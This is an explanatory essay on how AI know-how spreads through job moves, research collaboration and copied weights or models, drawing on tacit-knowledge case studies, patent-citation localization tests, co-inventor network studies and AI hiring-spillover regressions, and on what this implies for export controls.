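# How AI know-how spreads through people, research ties and copied models, and what export controls can reach

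## What AI know-how consists of and what carries it

AI know-how is the practical knowledge needed to build, train and run artificial intelligence systems. Some of it is recorded in documents and computer files, and some exists only in the heads of the people who do the work. Companies and governments care about it because it lets them get more from the same computing power. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American research organization RAND, cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months, which is close to a threefold gain in efficiency each year.

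Economists call it a knowledge spillover when one organization benefits from another's research without paying its full cost. Ideas spill over more readily than most goods because using an idea does not use it up, and because its owner has trouble keeping others from using it. For example, in 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, a neural network design that lets a model compare all the words in a passage at once, where older designs worked through them in order. OpenAI and most other developers of language models built on it without having paid for the research. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, observes that once someone has demonstrated a capability at the frontier, reproducing it tends to get cheaper as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads.

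How much knowledge spills over depends on its form. Written knowledge spreads wherever the document goes. Tacit knowledge is skill that its holder cannot fully write down and that others learn mainly by working with someone who has it. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea, held that we know more than we can tell. The sociologist Harry Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, uses a looser working definition that covers whatever scientists can pass on by personal contact but cannot, or have not, put into formulae, diagrams or instructions. This definition suits AI better because companies deliberately leave a good deal unpublished.

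### The laser that nobody built from the papers

Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) recounts that in 1970 Collins was wandering around the laboratories at the University of Essex, looking for a master's thesis topic, and ended up writing about a group that was trying to copy a new laser.

A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the device, the TEA laser, early that year. A gas laser needs an even electrical discharge through its gas, and at high pressure the discharge tends to collapse into an arc. The Canadian design prevented this with very short pulses that ran across the laser's axis. It was small and cheap, at roughly £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simple version could build another in a few days.

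In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied how people who had never built a TEA laser learned to build one. He interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and later members of the North American laboratories where the technique came from. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using only written sources, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Four of the twelve links through which the skill spread involved a person who went to work elsewhere for a time.

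Some of this was concealment. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article gives enough to prove the feat but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. The builders also did not know which details mattered. One source laboratory handed over equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that believed this could not make them, and Collins estimated that it lost perhaps six months and £2,000 unnecessarily. Lasers worked at another British laboratory, which had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and at an American one, which had used lengths of aluminium banister rail.

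People who had all the particulars but had never built the laser could not teach others to build it. Respondents described two attempts to learn from such a person, and both failed. Being near one another also did little to help laboratories share know-how. The one Scottish laboratory learned from Americans who had taken their doctorates under the same supervisor eight or ten years earlier, while the British universities, which saw one another as competitors, mostly kept apart. They made no contact even after Collins told them of each other's work.

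The case has limits, which Collins states. He picked a new and experimental field because tacit skill would show up clearly there, and he allows that a laboratory could always reinvent the device unaided. Later articles were also much better than the early ones. One gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. (The American group that set out to follow it began by telephoning the authors.)

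Laboratories can take many years to reproduce a reported result. Physicists at Moscow State University reported for about 20 years that sapphire crystals, once set ringing, ring for an extraordinarily long time, and laboratories at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow could not match the measurement. A Glasgow team managed it in the summer of 1999, after three exchange visits of about a week each. Some of what the team learned was very specific, such as greasing the thread that holds the crystal by running it across the bridge of the nose. More importantly, the team learned patience from the Moscow physicist, who would keep adjusting the apparatus for days after reaching a result that they would have accepted. A Glasgow scientist later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present, which showed that the skill had been passed on. Collins adds that such skills can become routine,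 sometimes because someone builds them into equipment that the next user only has to switch on.

### Papers, code, weights, recipes and judgment

Software can be packaged this way to a large extent, because the apparatus itself is a file. AI know-how has at least five parts. A paper describes a method and its results. Code is the program that implements the method. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model. A training recipe is the full set of choices behind a model: which data, in what proportions and order, with which settings. The fifth part is the judgment of experienced staff, who know which of these choices to worry about.

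*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much each part matters. It tested whether four AI agents could reproduce one central result from each of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. The best agent reproduced 41% of the papers released with code, data and weights. The best rate was 27% without weights, when the agent had to train the model itself, and 15% without code. For the strongest agent overall, the drop from a full release to no code is too large to attribute to chance, but the smaller drop from losing the weights could be due to chance. The test left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so the percentages understate what the best agents of 2026 can do, and the differences between them are more useful.

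The agents' failures look similar to those in the sapphire story. Their most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was to write the method out in code and never check any part of it against the paper's numbers. Failed attempts stopped after using, on average, only 29% of their computing budget.

Human readers get more out of a paper than these agents did. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an earlier effort in which the researcher Edward Raff reproduced 162 of 255 machine learning papers (64%) without using the original code. None of the laser builders whom Collins interviewed had succeeded from written sources alone. So the laser study probably understates how much people can learn from the written record in this field, at least for experiments of ordinary size.

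Some of the missing detail can also be recovered without meeting anyone. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, sort this detail by what an AI agent needs to fill it in. At the first level, R0, the agent has only the paper. R1 adds the text and code of the papers cited, R2 adds the errors and logs from trying to run the result, and R3 adds many other implementations from across the field. They define tacit knowledge as every decision that the agent cannot settle from R0 but can settle from R3. Their system works up through these levels, and over 40 recent papers it came within about 10% of the official code's performance on average.

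That is real progress, but the result depends partly on the definition. The definition excludes anything that stays unsettled even at R3, so the result cannot measure how much know-how only a person could supply. R3 also consists of code that people have released, and companies at the frontier release little of theirs.

The best public account of large training runs is *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), in which Hugging Face, a company that builds and hosts open models, describes how it made SmolLM3. The model is small by frontier standards, with 3 billion weights, and was trained on 11 trillion tokens (word fragments). The team had to restart the run after 1 trillion tokens. It also tracked down a subtle bug in how the system split work between chips. Changes that looked good in small experiments sometimes failed at full size. Hugging Face says that published reports leave out such episodes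 and that people learn training by doing it, so a team that trains a model every quarter will improve much faster than one that does so every year.

Trial and error can replace a teacher when trials are easy to repeat. Raff could try again the next day, and Glasgow could hang another crystal. A laboratory with only one chance to use a huge cluster can't learn this way, which is the main reason to expect experienced people to matter more at the frontier than the reproduction studies suggest. However, much of the know-how has already been written into code. Megatron-LM, a widely used program for spreading training across many chips, has about 93,000 lines in its core, and Hugging Face estimates that two or three people with enough computing could now carry out the main training of a model like Meta's Llama 3. If so, a very small number of people can have most of the know-how a competitor would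 need.

### Algorithmic insights and their six properties

RAND's report offers a vocabulary for the parts of know-how that are worth protecting. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve an AI system's efficiency, performance, ease of deployment or similar qualities. They divide them into three categories:

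- Training insights change what a model learns from or how it learns. They include architectures such as the transformer, methods of cleaning data, and scaling laws, which predict how performance grows with computing and data.
- Post-training insights improve a model after its main training, usually at low cost. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers steer the model, belongs here.
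- Inference insights make a finished model cheaper, faster or more capable in use, for example by storing its numbers at lower precision.

The definition covers both an idea and its practical implementation. It leaves out weights, raw data and machine learning knowledge that is already public.

Some insights leak far more easily than others, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list six properties that explain why. Four affect security: size, access (how many people need the insight to do their jobs), medium (where it is held), and observability (whether outsiders can infer it from a product). The other two, transferability and shelf life, affect how much the insight is worth to someone else. The table applies all six to the transformer and to a company's complete pipeline for training a large model.

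| Property | The transformer | A large training pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A short explanation or a few lines of pseudocode | Tens of thousands of lines of code, plus settings and data procedures |
| Access | Everyone who works on the model's code | Many engineers need a part; few need the whole |
| Medium | Papers, code, weights, and the heads of most people in the field | Private code, internal documents, staff memory |
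| Observability | Partly guessable from a model's speed and outputs; plain to anyone with the weights file | Mostly invisible from outside |
| Transferability | High: it works for text, images and sound | Mixed: much of it fits one company's machines and data |
| Shelf life | Long as a technique; as a secret it ended with publication | Probably short for exact settings, longer for lessons about what fails |

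The ideas in the left-hand column are hard to keep secret. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that an idea like the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party, and RAND's report finds no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. A pipeline's size gives it some protection, but it exists in several forms at once, so a rival can copy the code, steal the documents or get one of its builders to talk.

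Observability can reveal more than a company intends. When OpenAI presented its o1 models, it published results suggesting that extra computing at the time of answering improved performance, but it released neither code nor method. *Procedural Knowledge Libraries* (2025) describes how outside researchers tried to recreate the results anyway. They knew that a working method existed. A physicist similarly told Collins that another laser took so much patience to start that nobody would persist without knowing it could work.

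### What weights give and what insights give

Whoever obtains stolen or copied weights can immediately run the model and adapt it to new tasks, with no research program and far less computing than the original training took. An insight instead improves the models that its holder goes on to build, possibly over several generations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of someone obtaining reinforcement learning from human feedback before its publication, who would have had no model to deploy but could have made every later language model of their own markedly more useful.

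The value of a training recipe or a copied model depends on who receives it. A recipe is worth little to a group without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, except as something to sell to a group that has them. Using a model's weights requires much less. So a small organization would usually gain more from a copied model, while a well-equipped rival might prefer the recipe. The two overlap somewhat, because weights reveal some of the insights behind them, such as the network's design, which is visible in how the numbers fit together. Much more stays hidden, including the data, the order of training and everything the developers tried and dropped. A weights file is also a definite object, so an export rule can name it more easily than an idea.

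### Four carriers, and what distance should do to each

Know-how reaches another organization mainly through job changes, joint research, conversation, and copied files or outputs. People who change jobs carry the most, since they bring judgment as well as whatever recipes they remember. Distance should affect whether they move, because moving overseas is harder on a family than taking a job across town, but it should have little effect on the know-how they bring.

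Joint research lets people learn from each other without changing jobs. Partners can do much of the work through shared code and video calls, and in the sapphire case about three weeks together in person was enough for the rest. Distance should be a moderate obstacle, mostly at the start, before the partners have found each other and built trust.

Compact insights are easy to pass on in conversation, and the experts RAND consulted worried more about leaks through human contact than about any other kind. Chance conversations require people to be in the same place, so they should become much less common with distance, except at conferences. The example of the Scottish laser builders suggests that calls between old colleagues should not drop off in the same way.

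Distance should hardly matter for copied files and outputs. Sending a weights file abroad costs about as much as sending it next door, and an outsider who wants a model's answers, perhaps to train another model on them (known as distillation), needs only a way to query it. Security, the terms of access or the law can be obstacles. But someone who obtains the weights doesn't also get the people who would know what to change in the next model.

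## How researchers separate the effect of personal ties from the effect of distance

The Scottish laser builders got their know-how from old colleagues in America and very little from competitors nearby. But one case in a small field can't establish how much distance matters in general. Measuring that requires a record of who learned from whom across thousands of inventions. The economist Paul Krugman wrote in 1991 that knowledge flows "leave no paper trail", and thought economists should concentrate on other reasons why industries cluster.

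Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1992), in *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations*, argued that some knowledge flows leave a record in patent citations. A patent lists earlier patents it builds on and gives each inventor's home town. If neighbors learn more easily from each other, a patent should get an unusually large share of its citations from nearby inventors.

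Localization is the degree to which knowledge flows stay within a place beyond what would be expected from where the industry is located. Measuring it therefore requires an estimate of how many citations would be local because of the industry's location alone. Suppose that many citations to Stanford University's patents come from Silicon Valley. Stanford's neighbors may hear about its research first, but many Stanford patents concern semiconductors, and many of the people who work on semiconductors live in Silicon Valley, so many citations would come from there even if nobody ever talked to a neighbor.

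### The patent-citation test

Jaffe and colleagues dealt with this by giving every citing patent a partner for comparison. The test has four steps:

1. Choose the patents whose influence is to be traced. They took every successful American university application from 1975 (316 patents) and 1980 (482 patents). They matched these with corporate patents of the same class and year, some from the 200 firms with the largest research budgets and some from other firms.
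2. Find all later patents that cite them, which came to about 10,000 by the end of 1989. Set aside those that belong to the same organization as the cited patent, since a company that builds on its own work has not received a spillover.
3. For each citing patent, pick a control patent in the same technology class, with the same application year and the nearest possible grant date. The control has no connection with the cited patent.
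4. Place every patent where the largest group of its inventors lives. Then compare how often the citing patents come from the same place as the cited patent with how often the controls do.

The control rate estimates how many matches would occur merely because the industry is concentrated. Call it $\hat p_0$, call the rate for the citing patents $\hat p_c$, and let $n$ be the number of citations. The test statistic is

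$$t = \frac{\hat p_c - \hat p_0}{\sqrt{\left[\hat p_c(1-\hat p_c) + \hat p_0(1-\hat p_0)\right]/n}}$$

In an example with invented numbers, a group of Boston patents receives 1,000 citations, 80 of them from Boston. Of the 1,000 controls, 50 come from Boston. The rates are 8% and 5%, so the concentration of the industry accounts for 50 of the 80 local citations and leaves 30 to explain. The denominator is about 0.011, so $t$ is about 2.7, which is above 1.65, a value that chance alone would exceed only about one time in twenty.

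The actual results for the 1980 patents were stronger than that. Each cell gives the percentage of citing patents that came from the same place as the cited patent, then the percentage of control patents that did.

| Same place | University patents | 200 top research firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 69.3 vs 58.5 | 68.9 vs 60.0 | 70.4 vs 59.6 |
| State | 10.5 vs 4.1 | 13.6 vs 7.0 | 11.3 vs 5.2 |
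| Metropolitan area | 6.9 vs 1.1 | 8.8 vs 3.6 | 7.0 vs 2.3 |

Citing patents were two to six times as likely as controls to come from the same metropolitan area, but more than nine in ten citations came from somewhere else. The pattern was weaker for the 1975 patents, and for those from top research firms, citing patents were no more likely than controls to come from the same state or country. Because the 1975 citations were older on average, Jaffe and colleagues suspected that localization fades as knowledge spreads. They estimated that, for university patents, the share of citations from the same state fell from 9.7% for the earliest citations to 5.3% after ten years. The 1980 patents showed no such fading, possibly because the data covered too few years.

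A patent citation is a noisy sign that an inventor learned from an earlier patent. Its main purpose is legal, to mark off what is new in an invention, and the inventor may never have heard of the cited patent. *Inventors and the Geographical Breadth of Knowledge Spillovers* (Giuri and Mariani, 2007) cites estimates that examiners insert 41% of the citations in American patents and 93% of those in European ones. Jaffe and colleagues argued that this noise makes their test conservative, since an examiner has no reason to favor the inventor's neighbors.

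In *Patent Citations and the Geography of Knowledge Spillovers*, Thompson (2006) compared inventors' citations with examiners' citations in the same patent. American inventors' citations were 25% more likely than examiners' to point to a patent from the same state or metropolitan area. This comparison is useful because it needs no control patents, and the controls were soon criticized.

### Were the controls similar enough?

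A control patent is a fair comparison only if it comes from the same line of work as the patent it is compared with. Jaffe and colleagues matched patents on about 400 broad classes, such as "Robots", although the full classification had about 100,000. Firms making robot grippers might cluster in one city while the rest of the robot industry is spread around the country. A gripper patent would then get many local citations from other gripper patents, while its controls, which could concern any sort of robot, would mostly come from elsewhere. The test would show localization even if no gripper maker had learned anything from a neighbor.

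Thompson and Fox-Kean (2005), in *Patent citations and the geography of knowledge spillovers*, raised this objection and chose new control patents from much finer subclasses. With these controls, the excess of citations within the same state or metropolitan area disappeared, but the excess within the same country remained.

Henderson, Jaffe and Trajtenberg (2005) replied to the criticism of their original study in the same issue of the journal. They praised Thompson and Fox-Kean's data work but disputed some of their key assumptions and their reading of the detailed results. They also objected to the sample size, because a small sample can easily miss a modest effect. Thompson and Fox-Kean had started from patents granted in a single month, January 1976, and had only 2,122 controls left for their main result.

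Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Knowledge spillovers and patent citations*, later ran both versions on far more patents. They took all the relevant American patents granted in 1976, 1986, 1996 and 2006 and followed the citations to each group for about ten years. Under their strictest matching rule, a control patent had to share the citing patent's main subclass and at least one subclass with the cited patent.

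The 1976 result was the same as Thompson and Fox-Kean's. Under the strictest controls, 8.1% of citing patents and 7.3% of control patents came from the same metropolitan area as the cited patent, a gap that chance could explain. The earlier null result was therefore not due to its small sample. But from 1986 on, the gap was significant under every kind of control, and it grew during the years when the internet was expected to make distance irrelevant. For the 2006 patents, 14.1% of citing patents and 9.4% of controls matched by metropolitan area, and 78.0% and 58.1% matched by country.

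In their strictest comparison, Kwon and colleagues found close controls for only about a third of the 1976 citations and 43% of the 2006 ones, but they computed the citing rate from nearly all the citations. The citing and control rates therefore describe somewhat different sets of technologies. California also accounts for much of the growth, though there is a smaller increase without it. On balance, local citation in recent decades looks real, but its cause still has to be explained.

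### Counting the steps between inventors

When one Milan company keeps citing another, their engineers may be chatting over lunch, or one engineer may have worked for both companies and be citing their own earlier work. The standard test can't distinguish these cases because it removes companies' citations to themselves but leaves in citations that people make to their own work at a previous company.

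Breschi and Lissoni (2005), in *“Cross-Firm” Inventors and Social Networks*, used the names on patents to separate the effect of personal ties from that of geographic distance. They treated two people as linked if they had invented something together, and measured network distance as the number of links in the chain between two people. If Anna invents something with Bruno, who then changes firms and invents something with Carla, Anna is at distance 1 from Bruno and distance 2 from Carla. If no chain connects two people, their distance is infinite. Other researchers build the chains from shared papers or employers.

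Patents usually have several inventors, so Breschi and Lissoni measured the social distance between two patents by the closest pair of inventors, one from each team. The distance is 0 if the same person worked on both patents. They traced ties only through patents filed before the year of the citing patent, so that a tie could not be a result of the citation it was meant to explain.

Breschi and Lissoni called someone like Bruno, who has patented for more than one organization, a cross-firm inventor. About 15% of the 21,526 Italian inventors in their data fitted this description. Breschi and Lissoni could not tell which of them had changed jobs and which were consultants or academics working for several clients. But few of them moved to another city. About 91% of those who had patented for two organizations never did.

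They then repeated the standard test on 483 citations between Italian organizations, first with all the pairs, next without the pairs that shared an inventor, and finally without any pair connected by a chain of co-inventors. Whenever they dropped a citing patent or its control, they dropped the other too. Each cell again gives the percentage for citing patents, then for controls.

| Pairs included | City | Province | Region |
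|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25.1 vs 17.4 | 38.7 vs 29.8 | 53.8 vs 40.6 |
| None sharing an inventor | 12.5 vs 12.5 | 27.8 vs 25.8 | 46.1 vs 37.8 |
| None connected at all | 8.5 vs 10.9 | 21.8 vs 22.7 | 40.2 vs 33.8 |

When Breschi and Lissoni removed patents linked by a shared inventor, the excess localization disappeared at city level and was no longer significant at province level. This happened because a shared inventor connected 76 of the 483 citing patents to the patent they cited, but only 17 of the controls, and 92% of those 76 came from the same city as the cited patent. Some localization remained at the level of Italy's 20 regions. Breschi and Lissoni attributed it to the concentration of Italian invention in Lombardy in an earlier draft, *Mobility and Social Networks* (2003).

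Dropping pairs is a blunt way to use network distance, so they also put it into a regression. Let $p$ be the probability that a citing patent comes from the same place as the patent it cites. In simplified form, the model is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b_1 S + b_2 P + c\,M$$

Here $P$ is 1 if the two patents share an inventor, $S$ is 1 if only a longer chain connects them, and $M$ is 1 if the control also comes from that place, which accounts for the industry's concentration. Raising $e$ to the power of a variable's coefficient gives the factor by which that variable multiplies the odds. A shared inventor multiplied the odds that the two patents came from the same place by more than 100. A longer chain multiplied them by three to six, depending on the size of the area. In related work, Breschi and Lissoni found that the chance of a citation falls steeply with each step, and beyond four steps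 connected inventors cite each other no more than unconnected inventors do.

The sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect of distance. The exact tie at city level is based on 50 local patents in each group, and the 95% confidence interval runs from citing patents having odds of being local about a third lower than the other group's to odds about 50% higher.

People often become co-inventors because they live near each other, so removing everyone with a tie, which is meant to isolate the effect of proximity, also removes part of that effect. The Italian result is good evidence that local knowledge spreads through particular people and their contacts, but weaker evidence that it would spread just as well if they all lived far apart.

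The pattern also holds outside Italy. In *Mobility of skilled workers and coinvention networks*, Breschi and Lissoni (2009) repeated the analysis for American inventors in drugs, biotechnology and organic chemistry. After they accounted for mobile inventors and the networks around them, the effect of distance was "greatly reduced", though not zero. They concluded that geography matters mainly because researchers who change employers seldom relocate.

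### Citations from a city the inventor has left

Researchers can separate the two effects by studying inventors who move to another city, since they keep their old friendships but no longer live near those friends. If ties carry knowledge, people in the old city should keep citing the inventor's new work more than they would if only distance mattered.

Agrawal, Cockburn and McHale (2003), in *Gone But Not Forgotten*, looked for this in North American patents applied for in 1990. They counted inventors as movers if they had an earlier patent from a different metropolitan area. They found nearly 60,000 citations to movers' new patents, counting a citation once for each mover on the cited patent. They excluded inventors' citations to their own patents, so inventors who cited their own work after switching employers, as in the Italian data, could not produce the result.

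The former city supplied 5.1% of the citing patents and 3.4% of the controls. In other words, a citing patent was 50% more likely than a control to come from a place the inventor had left. For the inventor's current city the figures were 8.4% and 5.4%, an excess of 56%. Bayes' rule, which relates the two directions of a conditional probability, turns this into a statement about citing:

$$\frac{P(\text{citation} \mid \text{same place})}{P(\text{citation})} = \frac{P(\text{same place} \mid \text{citation})}{P(\text{same place})}$$

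The right-hand side is 5.1 divided by 3.4, or 1.5, so being in the inventor's former city is associated with a 50% higher chance of citing the new patent.

The excess could still be an effect of distance. People who move to New York often come from nearby Boston, and New Yorkers often deal with Boston anyway. Agrawal and colleagues therefore matched each former city with another city that was about as far from the inventor's new home and had a similar number of patents. For an inventor who had moved from Portland, Oregon, to Austin, Texas, the match was Seattle. In the smaller sample for which they could find matches, the excess was 1.6 percentage points in the former cities and 0.6 in the matched ones. They attributed the difference to lasting ties.

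The check is much less convincing in proportional terms. The excess was 61% of the control rate in the former cities and 67% in the matched ones, so the matched cities do as well as the former cities on the measure that produced the 50% figure. The former cities have more people in the inventor's own field, which raises their control rate, so the same proportional excess amounts to more percentage points there. Ties may therefore explain only part of the 50%.

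Breschi, Lenzi and colleagues (2010) provide better support in *The geography of knowledge spillovers* because they measured the ties directly. They extended this test with networks of co-inventors and found that these networks carry knowledge both to the places where mobile inventors live and to the places they have left. They called spatial distance "just a proxy for social distance".

Why would anyone keep up a tie that had lost its convenience? Agrawal and colleagues modeled a tie as an investment. Let $k$ be what it yields each period while two people live in the same place, $k^*$ what it yields after they separate, $m$ the chance of separating in any period and $r$ the interest rate. The value of the tie is then

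$$V = \frac{k + (m/r)\,k^*}{r+m}$$

If a tie is worth more at close range ($k > k^*$), a higher chance of moving makes it less valuable. People who expect to leave should then make fewer local friends, and the friendships they do make should be more lasting. The data fit the first prediction. The excess of citations from an inventor's current city was 35% for those who moved within a year and 58% for those who stayed.

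Living in the same place also raised the chance of a citation more when the two patents belonged to different fields (76%) than when they belonged to the same one (34%). Agrawal and colleagues explain that people in one field meet at conferences and read the same journals wherever they live, but a biologist and an engineer may need to live near each other to hear about each other's work.

### Why distance can look like the cause

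Taken together, these results show that personal ties explain much of the apparent effect of distance. Most people who change employers stay in the same area, where most of their former colleagues also are. Knowledge passes between them, so a study that looks only at location will find that knowledge spreads less as distance increases.

However, Breschi and Lenzi (2010) found in *Spatial patterns of inventors' mobility* that American inventors move short distances (around three hours' drive) and long distances (more than eight hours) in similar proportions. In the largest innovative areas, most moves in and out were from or to distant places. This can be consistent with the Italian evidence if most inventors who change jobs don't move home, but those who do often move far. But it also means that how local ties are depends on the labor market, and they could be less local in an industry that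 recruits worldwide.

Inventors' accounts also suggest that nearness plays a modest role. In the survey that Giuri and Mariani analyzed, inventors of 6,750 European patents reported whether discussions with people other than their co-inventors, at unaffiliated organizations, had contributed to the invention. Of these inventors, 54.6% had used no such contacts, 25.7% had used contacts both within and beyond an hour's travel, 14.9% had used only distant ones, and 4.8% had used only nearby ones. More educated inventors relied more on distant contacts, even after Giuri and Mariani accounted for how much inventors had moved between jobs.

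Thompson and Fox-Kean still found an excess of citations from the same country after applying finer controls, and Kwon and colleagues found that this excess was growing. Breschi and Lissoni's Italian study excluded citations from abroad, so it cannot show whether personal ties also explain this border effect. Ties plausibly explain some of it, since language, visas and family keep most careers within one country.

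### What patent citations miss in AI

The method depends on inventions that reach the patent office. Jaffe and colleagues pointed out in 1992 that ideas, algorithms and computer programs were not patentable as such, and that firms may prefer secrecy even where a patent is available. For one reason or the other, the most valuable AI know-how is largely missing from patent records. For example, a firm may learn from someone it hired from a rival which data mixtures ruin a training run, and no citation will record it.

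Patent citations are also slow compared with AI progress. Jaffe and colleagues followed citations for up to 14 years, and in the period they studied, the patent office usually took one to three years to decide on an application. At the pace of improvement cited in RAND's report, the computing needed for a given result falls more than twentyfold in three years. By the time a later patent cites a technique, the people who gained most from hearing about it early may have moved on.

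AI researchers publish many papers, so one could in principle run the same test on those papers. Each citing paper would be matched with a control paper on the same topic from the same month, and the authors' employers would indicate their locations. But a paper posted online is available in Beijing and San Francisco at the same moment, so citing it shows only that someone read it. The test might well find little localization, which would not show whether the know-how left out of the papers spreads as easily.

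Network distance carries over somewhat better, since papers name their authors and many researchers' job histories are public. But while two inventors on a patent have probably worked closely together, a technical report on a large model can list hundreds of authors, many of whom have never communicated. Counting each pair of coauthors as one step apart would make the whole field look more closely connected than it is. A record of who worked on which team, and who later left for which rival, would be a much better guide to where unpublished know-how has gone.

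## What firms learn when they hire AI staff from other firms

Job histories fill in some of what patent records miss. Many people post their employers, job titles and dates on professional networking sites, and data companies collect these profiles and sell them to researchers. The profiles show who left which firm for which rival, including people who have never patented anything. They don't show what anyone knew, so researchers have to infer from later events whether know-how moved with the person.

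### How job histories become a network

A labor-flow network is a map of firms linked by the workers who moved from one to another. *Employment Growth through Labor Flow Networks* (Guerrero and Axtell, 2013) presents the first such map of a whole economy, based on Finnish registers that record each employed resident's employer on the last day of the year. If someone worked for a bakery at the end of 2005 and for a shipyard at the end of 2006, the map links the two firms. *Global labor flow network reveals the hierarchical organization and dynamics* (Park, Wood and colleagues, 2019) presents a much larger map of over 4 million firms, based on the job histories of more than 500 million LinkedIn users.

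Making such a map for AI staff takes one extra step, which is to decide who they are:

1. Put each person's jobs in order of date.
2. Search the job titles and descriptions for terms such as "machine learning" or "computer vision", and mark the jobs that contain one as AI jobs.
3. Wherever an AI worker's next job is at a different firm, draw an arrow from the old employer to the new one.
4. Add up the arrows over a year or several years, so that each has a weight equal to the number of people who made the move.

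Once one person has moved between two firms, further moves between them are much more likely than chance would predict. *Organizational Labor Flow Networks and Career Forecasting* builds on this pattern. Personal ties could explain it, since people who have moved can recommend their old colleagues. But two firms in the same town and business would exchange staff even without those ties.

### Does it matter where a firm hires from?

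If AI specialists bring know-how with them, a firm should gain more by hiring them from a company that does a lot of AI work than from one that does little. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, tested this with about 460 million American job records from 2010 to 2023. They found about 1.2 million AI workers, or 0.2% of everyone in the data. Of the 3,502 public companies they studied, 2,189 had hired AI staff from other employers, nearly 16,000 in all.

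They describe each company's sources with a number called the AI pool:

$$P = \sum_i p_i \times \frac{\text{AI staff}_i}{\text{all staff}_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the company's AI hires over the past five years who came from firm $i$. If eight of the bank's ten specialists came from an online retailer where 1% of staff work on AI, and two from an insurer where 0.1% do, its AI pool is 0.82%. If all ten had come from the insurer, the pool would be 0.1%. Hiring twenty people in the same proportions would leave the pool unchanged, because it reflects where the hires came from but not how many there were.

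The AI pool then goes into a production function, an equation that relates what a firm sells to what it puts in:

$$\ln Y = \beta_1 \ln M + \beta_2 \ln K + \beta_3 \ln L + \beta_4 \ln A + \beta_5 \ln P + \text{controls}$$

$Y$ is sales, $M$ materials, $K$ capital, $A$ the firm's own AI staff and $L$ its other staff. The controls cover the industry, the year, advertising and research spending. The spillover coefficient, $\beta_5$, measures whether firms with the same inputs sell more when their AI staff come from AI-heavy employers. Wang and colleagues estimate it at 0.005, so a doubling of the AI pool is associated with about 0.35% more sales, or about $27 million a year for the average company in the sample.

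Their headline claim, that AI spillovers are two to three times as large as those from older information technology (IT), depends on adjusting for each group's share of the workforce. Earlier studies put the spillover from IT staff at 2% to 3%, compared with 0.5% for AI staff, so before the adjustment the IT spillover is four to six times as large. But IT staff made up about 2% of the workforce, ten times the share of AI staff. Dividing each spillover by the group's share gives 2.5 for AI and 1 to 1.5 for IT, a ratio of roughly 1.7 to 2.5. The claim is therefore about the spillover per worker. In the one regression that includes both groups, the coefficient is 0.002 for AI staff and 0.005 for other IT staff.

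The hiring may not have caused any of this. A well-run company can attract people from the best employers, and it would probably have sold more than other firms even without them. The regression compares different firms in the same industry and doesn't track whether each firm improves after changing where it hires. Wang and colleagues explain that firms' hiring sources change too little over time for such a comparison.

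They try to solve the problem with instrumental variables, which shift where a firm hires but affect its sales only through that hiring. The first is how strictly the source firms' states enforce non-compete agreements, contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor for some time after they leave. The second is the source firms' average AI pool. With these instruments, the estimated spillover rises slightly, to 0.007 and 0.008.

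Both instruments are weaker than they look because they use the weights $p_i$, which result from the firm's own recruiting. A strong firm that chooses to recruit in California gets a low enforcement score as a result. Wang and colleagues got similar results after leaving out firms based in California, but a firm in Ohio can recruit in California too. They also filled gaps in the data with industry averages. With no missing data, 3,502 firms over 14 years would give 49,028 observations. The regressions use 49,027, so they must include the filled-in values. The spillover is better treated as a small association.

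### Flat, experimental employers

Wang and colleagues also asked which source firms the gains came from. They scored each source firm on experimentation and flatness. They measured experimentation by the share of staff whose job descriptions mention things like prototypes or A/B tests, in which a company shows users two versions of a product to see which does better. Flatness meant having few layers of management. When they added either score to the equation, the coefficient on the AI pool itself fell to about zero. They concluded that hiring AI staff brings a clear benefit only if the staff come from flat, experimental firms.

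The proposed explanation is that people in flat and experimental firms work on a model all the way from raw data to users, and so learn things that a narrow specialist would not. Consistent with this, hires from these firms had more varied job titles and got larger raises when they moved. The companies that hired them also registered trademarks and patents more often.

This explanation is plausible and fits what Collins found about skill that people pick up only by doing the whole job. But when the equation included the scores for both traits, only flatness still mattered, and experimentation had no effect.

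Flatness is also oddly defined, as the number of employees divided by the number of management levels (at most 12). A company with 600,000 employees and 12 levels would score 50,000, while a startup with 30 employees and five levels would score 6. So the result may show only that firms benefit from hiring from big companies, which is what earlier studies found for IT and the opposite of what Wang and colleagues conclude. The flatness variable's maximum of 12 in their summary statistics adds to the doubt. If the regressions used the number of levels by mistake, a high score would mean a tall hierarchy.

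### A few firms receive most of the hires

A small group of firms receives a growing share of the AI staff who change employers, along with whatever know-how they bring. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps moves between listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. Among firms that hired at least one AI worker from another firm, the top tenth received 55.8% of the hires in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. Other kinds of hiring were even more concentrated, with the top tenth receiving about 83% throughout.

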